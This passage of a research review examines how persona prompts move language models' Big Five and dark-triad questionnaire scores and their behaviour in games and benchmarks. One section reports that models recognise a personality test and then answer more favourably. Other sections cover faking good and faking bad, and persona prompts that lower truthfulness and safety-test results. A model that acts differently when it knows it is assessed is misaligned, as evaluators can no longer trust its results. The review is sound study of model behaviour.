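| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.4 | 56.2, 63.3, 97.2 | 50.8 | 47.2 | 55.2 |

Psychopathy rose less than the other two dark traits only in GPT-4, and even there one template raised it almost to 100. In GPT-3.5 and Mistral, it rose the most of the three. Its average final score was lower mainly because one template worked badly on GPT-4 and because psychopathy started from a lower baseline.

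There is still some evidence that psychopathy is harder to raise by prompting than the other dark traits. The template that got GPT-4 to only 37.3 on psychopathy got it to 98.5 on Machiavellianism and 99.1 on narcissism. Llama 2 13B Chat also scored about 10 points lower than the 7B version when prompted for high psychopathy, but 10 points higher when prompted for Machiavellianism and 13 points higher when prompted for narcissism. Lee and colleagues suggest that psychopathy is the dark trait closest to the harms that safety training targets. If so, the training might keep psychopathy from rising along with the other dark traits, which would make the traits look more distinct than they are.

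Lee and colleagues' tables of prompted scores cover only the target trait, but they also report correlations between traits in prompted models. These point to much more leakage than Kumar and colleagues' matrix does:

| Pair | People | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism and narcissism | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Machiavellianism and psychopathy | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Narcissism and psychopathy | 0.50 | 0.95 |
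| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −0.47 | −0.86 |
| Agreeableness and narcissism | −0.36 | −0.76 |
| Agreeableness and psychopathy | −0.24 | −0.65 |

(The human figures come from different studies than the ones used earlier, so they differ somewhat.)

Extreme prompts inflate correlations like these, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues also used extreme prompts. If Lee and colleagues calculated the correlations across the high and low prompts for these four traits, off-target traits would have to move about two thirds as far as the target to produce a typical correlation of 0.94 among the dark traits. In Kumar and colleagues' matrix, off-target traits moved about a fifth as far as the target.

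The models differ, and Lee and colleagues plotted these relationships for GPT-3.5, which is several generations older. The test format could matter even more. On the SD-3, a Machiavellian character can give a middling answer about being a natural leader. TRAIT offers no middle option and counts only which option the model prefers. A character that slightly prefers selfish options could choose them in nearly every scenario and score close to 100 on all three dark traits.

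TRAIT's scenarios can also involve more than one trait. In one extraversion question, someone is invited to an exclusive show the night before a crucial deadline. The two options scored as extraverted are to go to the show, and the others put the project first. GPT-4 chose to stay home and work, which counts as low extraversion but might just as well reflect high conscientiousness.

### Asking for an impression instead of a trait

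A prompt can also give a model a reason to look good or bad without naming any trait. When people try to look good or bad on a personality test, psychologists call it faking good or faking bad. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3. They used TRAIT's questions for the dark traits and compared each result with a neutral condition in which they told the model that nobody would judge its answers.

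Four prompts described a situation, and the model had to infer what impression would help. Two more explicitly instructed it to make a bad impression.

| Prompt | Situation | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, job | applying to a psychological treatment centre | fell in most models | fell in all seven, often from near zero |
| Good, legal | court review of readiness for release | smaller and less consistent falls | mostly small falls, but rose in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
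| Bad, job, implied | applying for a senior role that involves hurting employees | rose in most models | rose in some, changed little or fell in many |
| Bad, legal, implied | assessment that could lead to treatment instead of prison | mixed | mixed |
| Bad, job, explicit | same role, with an instruction to look ruthless and strategic | rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models | large rises in several models, but more variable |
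| Bad, legal, explicit | same assessment, with an instruction to look severely impaired | substantial rises, smaller than for the job | substantial rises, smaller than for the job |

Neither good-impression prompt mentions manipulation, grandiosity or callousness, yet most models' scores for manipulation and grandiosity fell together in the job setting. Psychopathy scores had little room to fall because most models scored close to zero in the neutral condition. Mistral Large 3 started with a relatively high psychopathy score, which fell substantially under both prompts.

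Psychopathy results were also uneven under the prompts that only implied making a bad impression. A low starting point can't explain this, because the scores had plenty of room to rise. Popa and colleagues suggest that these prompts were ambiguous and that safety training may discourage strongly antisocial answers. A model could easily interpret the legal prompt as a reason to appear harmless. The explicit instructions produced much larger rises, so most of the models could evidently give dark answers when the goal was clear.

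However, the "ruthless strategic profile" in the explicit job prompt is close to a description of Machiavellianism, and a candidate who provides one is trying to impress the employer. The prompt therefore isn't purely a request to look bad, and the large rise in Machiavellianism is weak evidence about an evaluative factor. The rise in narcissism is more interesting because the prompt doesn't mention vanity or entitlement, although a leadership role may suggest dominance.

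The legal version asks the model to simulate severe psychological deficits, which has little to do with manipulation or grandiosity. A rise in those traits may not show that "bad" spreads from one trait to another, because half the options in every TRAIT question count as high, so answering at random gives a score of about 50. A model that pretended to be confused could gain almost 50 points on psychopathy without expressing any callousness. GPT-4.1's results are also less certain here, because 37% to 61% of its answers were missing or filtered, particularly in this condition.

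Popa and colleagues also report an index from −1 to +1 that compares how many answers switched from low to high with how many switched the other way. It measures how one-sided the changes were, not how large. If ten answers in a thousand switch, all from high to low, the trait score falls by one percentage point but the index is −0.91. An index near −1 or +1 for a trait that started near zero can therefore reflect a trivial change.

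Trait prompts seem to separate the dark traits and impression prompts seem to move them together, but some of the joint movement may come from the test. The best separation came from the SD-3, while Popa and colleagues used TRAIT, on which Lee and colleagues found near-perfect correlations even with trait prompts. Giving the SD-3 under Popa and colleagues' prompts, or TRAIT under Kumar and colleagues', would show how much the test contributes.

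### When a model can tell it is being assessed

Salecha and colleagues provide better evidence for a joint shift, because they used an ordinary 100-item Big Five questionnaire and didn't ask for any impression. GPT-4 gave more favourable answers on all five traits when it received twenty questions at once. All eight models they compared, which date from 2024 or earlier, showed the same tendency. Going from one question to ten shifted trait scores by an average of 0.12 points in Llama 2, 0.34 in GPT-3.5, 0.41 in Claude 3 Opus, 0.67 in Llama 3 and 0.71 in GPT-4.

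Salecha and colleagues think the shift happens because a batch of questions reveals the purpose of the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey from five random questions more than 90% of the time. The researchers also gave GPT-4 a single question and told it the question came from a Big Five survey. This had about the same effect as giving it five questions, so the shift doesn't depend on seeing several questions at once. But recognition isn't the only influence on the size of the shift, because GPT-3.5 recognised the survey only 45% of the time and still shifted nearly as much as Claude 3 Opus.

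A tendency to agree with statements is a less likely explanation. Its effects should largely cancel out on the original questionnaire, where agreeing raises the trait score on half the items and lowers it on the other half. Salecha and colleagues also tested it with two rewritten questionnaires. GPT-4's scores shifted by 0.76 points when agreement always meant a higher trait score, and by 0.37 when it always meant a lower one. If agreement were the only cause, the second shift would have been towards the unfavourable poles on every trait except neuroticism. Assuming that agreement adds as much to the first shift as it takes from the second, the average of the two, about 0.57 points, is the effect of desirability. Paraphrasing the items, changing their order and varying the randomness of the model's answers made little difference.

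The favourable profile isn't the same in every setting. Lee and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with Tulu 2, a version that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. Most of the differences were favourable. After the training, agreeableness was 22.9 points higher and conscientiousness 10.4 points higher, while neuroticism was 16.5 points lower and each dark trait at least 35 points lower. But extraversion was 22.9 points lower and openness 8.2 points lower, whereas both rose when GPT-4 recognised a personality test. Scenarios like the one with the deadline may explain part of the fall in extraversion. A good assistant may also be quieter and more conventional than the ideal person on a questionnaire, in which case "good" doesn't always move the traits in the same directions.

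The same language model can shift several traits together under one prompt and separate them under another. In the linear model used earlier, α is the effect of an instruction about a particular trait and β is the effect of how favourable the whole description is. Researchers can use trait prompts to show that α is large and a cue that names no trait to show that β isn't zero. GPT-4.1 is an example of both. Fitz and colleagues got it to combine very low agreeableness and conscientiousness with high extraversion, and Popa and colleagues found that it had some of the largest rises in dark traits under their explicit prompts, at least among the answers it gave. A model that can separate traits on request may therefore still shift them together when the prompt only makes one kind of character seem advantageous.

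The effect of a prompt that does both is less clear. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) has a suitable design for studying this: the same personas answer a Big Five test twice, once instructed to be honest and once to fake good. For each trait, it divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas. If the instruction to fake good adds to the persona's traits, an anxious persona and a calm one should both become less neurotic by a similar amount. If it overrides the persona, the anxious one should change much more, and the two should end up with nearly the same neuroticism score.

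## Whether off-target changes appear in free text and behaviour

Nearly all the evidence so far consists of answers to test questions, and a prompt can supply some of those answers directly through item echo. Users mostly see what the model writes, what it decides and what it gets right or wrong, so if traits separate only on questionnaires, that has little practical importance.

### Social media posts

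Serapio-García and colleagues reused the 2,250 prompts from their single-trait experiment, but had the model write Facebook status updates on topics such as work, family, romance and television instead of rating statements. Flan-PaLM 540B wrote up to 100 updates per prompt. Three other models wrote up to 20 at a time, 25 times per prompt, for a target of 1.125 million updates each. Apply Magic Sauce, a separate program trained to predict personality from people's real status updates, then scored the text.

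The table gives the rank correlation between the level the prompt asked for and the level the program found.

| Model | Extra. | Agree. | Consc. | Neur. | Open. | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

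The prompts clearly affected the posts. But the correlations cover only target traits, and a purely evaluative factor could produce the same ones. The preprint gives no off-target text scores for any model. The posts are public, like the questionnaire data, so researchers could compute a response matrix for free text too.

A few sample posts from Flan-PaLM 540B hint at what that matrix might contain. Two of them don't fit an evaluative factor, which should make a calm persona more diligent and an extraverted one kinder. In the post for extremely low neuroticism, a contented 32-year-old lives with their parents, plays video games all day and doesn't want a job. In the post for extremely high extraversion, a man hides several girlfriends from his wife, and his friends have to stop him punching a bar manager. Other posts do fit the factor. The introvert mentions anxiety and medication for depression,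 and the person with low openness insults people over politics. These posts may not be typical, because the researchers picked the ones with the most extreme scores on the target trait.

Models can still echo the prompt's adjectives in free text. The researchers expected less of this copying in posts than in questionnaire answers, but one sample for high openness includes "I'm pretty adventurous and spontaneous", and "spontaneous" is one of the prompt's adjectives for that trait. "Depressed", another adjective from the prompts, is among the most frequent words in the high-neuroticism posts. A program that scores vocabulary will count these words toward the trait whether or not the rest of the post fits the character.

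The scoring program could also create leakage itself. Suppose it learned from real users that swearing goes with both low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. A prompt for low agreeableness that produced more swearing would then lower both scores, even if nothing in the posts was careless. An off-target matrix from this program would therefore need to be compared with posts by real people, or with human readers' ratings of the same posts.

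Serapio-García and colleagues also found that questionnaire scores correlated with text scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. Extreme prompts like these inflate correlations, so the higher figure doesn't mean that models' questionnaire answers are more revealing than people's.

### Dialogues with a role and a style

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another agent. The prompt either named no trait or listed five or six adjectives for the high end of one trait, such as "appreciative, forgiving, generous, kind, and sympathetic" for agreeableness. It also made the model a chat partner, or a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop, and told it to be as emotional as possible, as rational as possible, or neither. They ran each of the 54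 combinations 20 times in English and 20 times in Japanese, for 1,080 conversations per language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the model's character in each conversation on all five traits from 1 to 5.

This design produces scores on every off-target trait for each trait prompt. Nagao and colleagues show those scores only as radar charts without printed values, and their statistical tests cover only the target trait. The figures below, from those tests, estimate the share of the variation in each trait's score that each part of the prompt explains. They cover English conversations where the prompt named either that trait or none.

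| Measured trait | Naming the trait | Role | Expressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |

(The rest comes from combinations of the three and from differences between conversations with the same prompt.)

Telling the model to be emotional or rational changed its agreeableness score more than telling it to be kind and generous did. One reason may be that GPT-5.2 is agreeable by default, so a prompt for high agreeableness can't raise the score much. Neuroticism had plenty of room to rise, and in casual chat the neurotic character received the maximum score in every conversation, whatever the style.

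The role and style instructions name no trait, so every change they cause is off-target. Nagao and colleagues describe these changes for conversations without a trait prompt:

| Instruction | Changes towards the favourable pole | Changes towards the unfavourable pole |
|---|---|---|
| Be emotional | agreeableness rose | conscientiousness fell, neuroticism rose |
| Be rational | conscientiousness rose | extraversion and openness fell |
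| Act as salesperson or customer, compared with chatting | conscientiousness rose | openness fell |

An evaluative factor doesn't explain the pattern, because it would have moved all the traits towards their desirable poles or all towards their undesirable ones. Copying the correlations found in people doesn't explain it either, because agreeable people tend to be less neurotic and conscientious people slightly more open. The opposition between conscientiousness and openness also appeared in the questionnaire studies by Fitz and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, so it isn't confined to self-description.

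With no trait prompt but an instruction to be emotional, the character, Alice, confides that she feels overwhelmed and lonely, and asks for help texting her sister. With an instruction to be rational, she spends the conversation ranking someone's tasks for Monday by deadline and effort. The rating prompt defines conscientiousness partly as giving structured responses, and nearly all of Alice's responses are structured when she is told to be rational. The leakage here probably occurs because what the instruction asks for overlaps with what the rater counts as the trait.

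The model's role also limited the effect of the trait prompts. When Nagao and colleagues mapped the five-trait profiles by similarity, the salesperson's profiles formed a fairly tight cluster, except for the neurotic one. Most trait prompts therefore changed the salesperson's profile relatively little, on either the target trait or the others. A response matrix from casual chat may not apply to the same model when it is assigned a job.

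Model ratings, like human ones, can show a halo effect. Gemini rated all five traits in one reply, so if Alice seemed pleasant, several scores could have risen together. When Nagao and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rate the English conversations too, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. The two models' average scores for each prompt typically differed by about 0.5 points on conscientiousness and extraversion, so smaller off-target changes would be hard to trust. Asking for each trait in a separate request would reduce the halo problem, and comparison with human ratings would show whether both models make the same mistakes.

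### Cooperation in a repeated game

Behaviour in a game can be measured without a rater, because the players' choices are recorded. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

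The researchers measured each model's Big Five scores with a 44-item questionnaire. They then put those scores into the prompt with a short description of each, and changed one trait at a time to 1 or 5 while keeping the other four at their measured values. Agreeableness influenced cooperation the most in all three models.

These results give one column of a behavioural response matrix, showing how five induced traits affect one behaviour. If the traits acted only through a shared evaluative factor, with equal effects, conscientiousness and emotional stability would have increased cooperation as much as agreeableness did. Agreeableness dominated instead, which counts against that explanation, but the test is weakened by item echo, here with a game move in place of a questionnaire item. At level 5, the agreeableness description tells the model that it is "highly cooperative and trusting",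 and the game then offers an action called "Cooperate". No other trait's description mentions cooperation.

The other descriptions also contain little evaluation. A model with very low conscientiousness is "highly spontaneous and flexible", which could be a compliment, and one with very low openness prefers familiar approaches. The description of low agreeableness is much less flattering, with a model that is confrontational and puts self-interest first. Changing conscientiousness or openness had small effects, but these don't rule out an evaluative factor, because the descriptions of those traits were so mild. Renaming the two actions "A" and "B" and removing "cooperative" from the prompt would make a better test. So would a harsher description of low conscientiousness.

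Agreeableness is also associated with cooperation when all the traits vary. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash received scores on all five traits and interacted with neighbours in a simulated space. Agreeableness had the strongest correlation with how often an agent cooperated, at 0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation. More agreeable agents also had slightly more neighbours and moved around less.

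Studies of people link personality to cooperation less consistently. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarises a study by Kagel and McGee in which agreeableness predicted cooperation in a repeated game. Lönnqvist and colleagues instead found that low neuroticism and high openness predicted cooperation, but only when people played for real money. In hypothetical games, personality did not predict cooperation. A language model always plays for hypothetical stakes, so a strong link between its assigned personality and its choices may mean that it follows descriptions more literally than people follow their own dispositions.

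Cooperating can also leave the player worse off, so the favourable pole of a trait doesn't always lead to the better outcome. An agent that cooperates for ten rounds against an opponent that always defects scores 0 points to the opponent's 50. If the agent had defected every round too, each would have scored 10.

### Knowledge, honesty and ethics tests

Fitz and colleagues put their single-trait prompts in front of standard benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. MMLU tests general knowledge. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats false beliefs that are common among people, and ETHICS tests moral judgement in five areas, including common sense and duties (deontology). If one evaluative factor controlled the model's behaviour, every unfavourable prompt should make the results worse and every favourable one should improve them or leave them alone. These are the main changes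 they describe, compared with the same model without a persona:

| Prompt | Pole | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | favourable | ETHICS deontology: +3.5 in GPT-4.1, +6.9 in Llama 3 70B, small fall in Llama 4 |
| Low conscientiousness | unfavourable | safety tests: −20 to −40 in all three; MMLU also fell substantially |
| High extraversion | favourable | TruthfulQA: −4.6 in GPT-4.1, −6.8 in Llama 4, −9.4 in Llama 3 |
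| High neuroticism | unfavourable | ETHICS common sense: −10.5 in Llama 3 70B, much less in GPT-4.1 |

Conscientiousness and neuroticism broadly fit the prediction, but extraversion has the opposite effect to the one predicted in all three models. Fitz and colleagues connect this to evidence that extraverted people manage impressions and are more willing to deceive. Alternatively, any extreme persona may make the model attend less to the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because the equally extreme prompt for high conscientiousness improved some results. Comparing high with low extraversion would test this better than comparing high extraversion with no persona.

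The effect of low conscientiousness also seems to depend on the specific behaviour the prompt describes. When the prompt combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, MMLU fell by less than 3 points in GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B. The combined prompt and the prompt for low conscientiousness alone are both entirely unfavourable, so an evaluative factor predicts about the same loss for each. The prompt for low conscientiousness alone describes someone extremely lazy, negligent and careless, who would get exam questions wrong. Adding the other two traits probably weakened the effect of that description.

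A robustness check shows how much the size of these effects can vary. Fitz and colleagues reworded the conscientiousness prompts in different tones, changed the order of the adjectives and varied the randomness of the answers. These are some of the averages:

| Measure | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, correct | 79.9% | 66.5% |
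| ETHICS common sense, correct | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| ETHICS justice, correct | 74.3% | 69.6% |
| Hazardous biology questions, correct | 84.9% | 82.3% |
| Changed its answer when challenged | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The differences in accuracy range from about 3 to 14 points, far below the 20 to 40 points in the main results, so the largest losses may depend on the exact wording or the model. The paper also gives inconsistent standardised effects for MMLU, 1.78 in the text and 0.95 in the table of results. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Lower accuracy isn't always harmful, since a model that answers fewer questions about biological weapons correctly is arguably less dangerous.

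The largest difference by far is in the last row. This test records whether the model gives in after its answer to a factual question is rejected. The low-conscientiousness character gave in about three quarters of the time. The first phrase in its prompt is "extremely unsure", which instructs the model to lack confidence, so the result may be very weak evidence that carelessness leaks into submissiveness.

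### Comparing questionnaire changes with behaviour

Fitz and colleagues gave the same models questionnaires and benchmarks under the same prompts, which makes it possible to check whether an off-target change in one goes with a change in the other. The comparison below shows changes from the model without a persona, with questionnaire results converted back into points on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and prompt | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Psychopathy | Benchmark change |
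|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, neutral on all five traits | −1.1 | −1.0 | +1.4 | TruthfulQA +3.9 |
| GPT-4.1, high extraversion | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.6 | TruthfulQA −4.6 |
| GPT-4.1, low agreeableness, low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | −3.0 | −2.0 | +3.6 | ETHICS common sense −26.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, high neuroticism | −2.3 | −2.3 | +3.2 | ETHICS common sense −10.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, low agreeableness, low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | −2.8 | −2.7 | +3.7 | ETHICS common sense −22.0 |

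The neutral and extraverted prompts raised GPT-4.1's psychopathy score by nearly the same amount, but one made the model more truthful and the other made it less so. With the neutral prompt, the model's questionnaire scores changed a lot, making it appear less agreeable, less conscientious and more psychopathic, yet Fitz and colleagues found small and mostly positive changes on the safety tests. As suggested earlier, the model was probably carrying the word "neither" over from the prompt into its questionnaire answers.

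Results from the high-neuroticism prompt support the questionnaires better. The prompt mentions neither morality nor diligence, but it lowered Llama 3 70B's agreeableness and conscientiousness scores by 2.3 points each and also made the model's moral judgements worse. In GPT-4.1, the same prompt lowered those scores by only 1.2 and 1.7 points and affected moral judgement much less. Two models are too few to establish a relationship, but we would expect this pattern if some off-target changes in questionnaire scores reflect a real change in how the character behaves.

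Other studies found a weaker connection between self-reports and behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues report that persona prompts moved models' self-reports in the intended direction but had little consistent effect on their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, mentioned earlier, also found a weak correlation, about 0.06, between questionnaire scores and behaviour.

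Persona prompts can still change behaviour, since Sakai's and Fitz's groups both found clear effects. The results may differ because some prompts describe the behaviour being tested more closely than others. "Cooperative" is nearly an instruction to choose "Cooperate", and "unsure" is nearly an instruction to back down. When the behaviour is further from the prompt's wording, the model has to work out what a person with that trait would do, and it may instead answer as it normally does. Testing the same behaviours with and without the matching words in the prompt would show whether this is right.

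The argument against a single evaluative factor assumed that questionnaire scores reflect the traits a model expresses. That assumption now looks unsafe, because an off-target score can move by a point or more without any matching harm to behaviour, as with the neutral prompt, and a stable off-target score doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. To show that dispositions move separately, researchers would need a response matrix whose columns are behaviours, such as sharing money for agreeableness and finishing a tedious task for conscientiousness, and prompts that don't mention those behaviours.

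## How traits vary together when the prompt names none

A persona prompt can describe a gardener or a retired teacher without mentioning personality, which leaves the model to fill in the traits. The correlations among those traits are the default that a trait prompt has to override, so separating two traits is less of an achievement if the model doesn't already link them.

### Everyday biographies

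Serapio-García and colleagues measured how traits vary together by default before they tried any trait prompts. They gave two questionnaires to 1,250 profiles, which covered every combination of 50 biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five answer scales. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires should correlate strongly, while correlations between different traits, such as extraversion on one and agreeableness on the other, should be low. These are called discriminant correlations. The preprint gives the average same-trait correlation and its average gap from the discriminant correlations, so subtracting the gap from the same-trait average gives the discriminant average.

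| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Different ÷ same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The last column roughly corrects for noise. If two questionnaires give only moderately similar scores for extraversion, the measured correlations between extraversion and other traits will also be too low. The human correlations given at the start average 0.31 after a similar correction, so traits appear to be more strongly correlated in all of these models than in people.

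The gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations widened from 0.23 in Flan-PaLM 8B to 0.51 in the 540B model. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that larger models distinguish the traits better, but three quarters of the increase came from higher same-trait correlations, so the main difference is that the larger model scored more consistently on each trait.

These figures probably overstate any evaluative factor, for two reasons. First, the averages ignore signs, so a correlation of −0.4 between extraversion and conscientiousness counts the same as one of +0.4, although only the positive one fits an evaluative factor.

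The second is that the profiles differ in format as well as in biography. Suppose one answer scale makes a model choose the middle option more often. Chatbots usually describe themselves favourably, so their scores on the four favourable traits would fall towards 3 and their neuroticism scores would rise towards it. Across profiles, this would look the same as an evaluative factor, even if no biography affected more than one trait. If format accounted for 20% of the variance in every trait this way, it alone would produce correlations of 0.20. It would also raise each trait's correlation between the two questionnaires, because each profile kept its format across both.

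Calculating the correlations separately within each of the 25 formats would remove this effect. Each format has only 50 biographies, too few for a precise estimate, but averaging the correlations across formats would show whether they shrink.

### Two thousand invented people

de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, avoided the format problem by using the same instructions and answer scale for everyone. They had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and three short phrases. One is a 24-year-old graphic designer who always has her sketchbook with her. GPT-4 Turbo then filled in the BFI-10, the Short Dark Triad and an eight-item sensation-seeking scale for each person. It did this ten times per questionnaire with the items in a different order, and the researchers averaged the answers.

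A principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of items that capture the most variation, gave five components for the ten BFI items, each made up of the two items for one trait. This shows that the items for a trait vary together, but not that the traits are unrelated. The method allowed the components to correlate, so five moderately correlated traits could produce the same result.

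In the components, the two items for each of the five traits moved in opposite directions. Because one item in each pair is reverse-scored, this rules out the possibility that the personas differed mainly in how readily the model agreed with statements, which would have made both items rise together.

The correlations between the trait scores are more informative:

| Pair of traits | Sign an evaluative factor predicts | GPT-4 personas | People |
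|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and agreeableness | + | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | + | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| Extraversion and openness | + | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion and neuroticism | − | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | + | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness and openness | + | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | − | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | + | −0.26 | 0.20 |
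| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | − | −0.24 | −0.43 |
| Openness and neuroticism | − | 0.29 | −0.17 |

(The human figures are the corrected ones used earlier.)

With neuroticism reversed, the average correlation between traits is 0.03 for the personas and 0.31 for people. Averaging absolute values would misleadingly raise the personas' figure to 0.19.

The first principal component of these correlations accounts for about 34% of the variance in the five traits, compared with 20% if the traits were unrelated and about 45% in people. In people, all five traits contribute to the component in their favourable direction. In the personas, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism (the Stability cluster) rise together as openness falls, and extraversion hardly contributes. The personas' component therefore isn't a general good-versus-bad factor. Conscientiousness and openness also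 moved in opposite directions under the trait prompts of Fitz's and Jiang's groups, so this opposition appears whether or not the prompt names a trait.

Adding the dark triad makes the first component look more evaluative. It then accounts for about 39% of the variance in eight traits, and these are its loadings:

| Trait | Loading |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.83 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.79 |
| Narcissism | 0.76 |
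| Neuroticism | 0.49 |
| Extraversion | 0.48 |
| Openness | 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.52 |
| Agreeableness | −0.66 |

Six of the eight traits have the sign on this component that a "bad person" factor predicts, but extraversion and openness have the opposite sign. The model's unpleasant characters tend to be outgoing. Psychopathy correlates with extraversion at 0.50, compared with 0.01 in people. A tendency to agree with test items could contribute to this component, because agreeing with most Short Dark Triad items raises the trait score. Even so, the three dark traits correlate with one another at only 0.52 to 0.55, whereas Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 or more in prompted models, though on a different test.

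GPT-4's default personas may hide some of the tendency for desirable traits to vary together, because so few of them are bad people. When the prompt named no traits, GPT-4 invented almost no lazy people, and the average rating for "does a thorough job" was 4.89 out of 5. Peabody and Goldberg's students produced much higher correlations when they described people they disliked as well as people they liked. De Winter and colleagues also generated 2,000 film-style characters, whose psychopathy scores varied about four times as much as those in the original set. Their trait correlations also differed more from the original set's than those of personas meant to be realistic did. The default correlations therefore depend partly on the kinds of characters generated, and no single correlation matrix can represent them.

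De Winter and colleagues suggest that the personas' correlations might be purer than human ones, because people's self-ratings include a tendency to look good. GPT-4 Turbo was rating somebody else, so that bias shouldn't apply. This could explain why the correlations are smaller, but it doesn't obviously explain why more imaginative personas were rated as more anxious and less conscientious. A stereotype of the disorganised, sensitive artist is a simpler explanation.

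### Personas written from questionnaire answers

In *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), five models received completed questionnaires and wrote a persona to fit each one. The questionnaire had 24 yes-or-no items on extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (a tendency towards aggression and antisocial behaviour) and giving socially desirable answers. The 826 sets of answers came from GPT-4o, not from people. Each persona then took the BFI, which also measures agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The original questionnaire has no scales for these three traits, so the models had to infer them.

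| Model | Agree. | Consc. | Open. | Neur. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | −0.44 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | −0.68 | 0.43 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.68 | −0.62 | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.58 | −0.50 |
| People | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.43 | −0.36 |

(Each figure is a correlation with extraversion, which for the models comes from the 24-item questionnaire.)

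Agreeableness, openness and neuroticism have the signs that an evaluative factor predicts, but conscientiousness does not in the three most capable models. In those models, extraverted characters were less conscientious, as they were among the 2,000 invented people. Extraversion may not fully explain the unexpected sign, because the original questionnaire also includes items about things like worrying over mistakes at work.

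These correlations can also make small changes look large. Extraversion varied widely in this population because most personas had nearly all the extraverted answers or nearly none, while conscientiousness hardly varied. In Claude, the correlation between the two traits was −0.68, but going from no extraverted answers to all six would lower conscientiousness by only about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. The response matrices for trait prompts show changes in points, so they aren't directly comparable with correlations across personas.

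Amidei and colleagues also changed the input answers to give the highest possible neuroticism or psychoticism score, while keeping the other answers the same. The new personas then retook the original questionnaire, on which each trait runs from 0 to 6.

| Model | Neuroticism when maximised | Psychoticism when maximised | Change in extraversion with maximum psychoticism | Change in neuroticism with maximum psychoticism |
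|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.00 | 5.51 | +0.03 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 5.96 | 4.75 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.91 | 4.50 | +0.32 | −0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.05 | 3.12 | +1.19 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.94 | 2.75 | +0.51 | +0.30 |

The researchers describe this as models softening extreme traits. All five models softened psychoticism, but only GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama softened neuroticism. A general preference for favourable characters can't explain this difference, since both traits are undesirable. Safety training is again a possible reason. The psychoticism scale is also less reliable than the other two, even in the input answers.

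The stability of the other traits in Claude and GPT-4o is unsurprising, because the input still contained explicit answers about them. The descriptions also repeated some questionnaire items almost word for word, another case of item echo. Where extraversion did change noticeably, it rose along with psychoticism, whereas an evaluative factor would make it fall.

### Occupations, moods and political views

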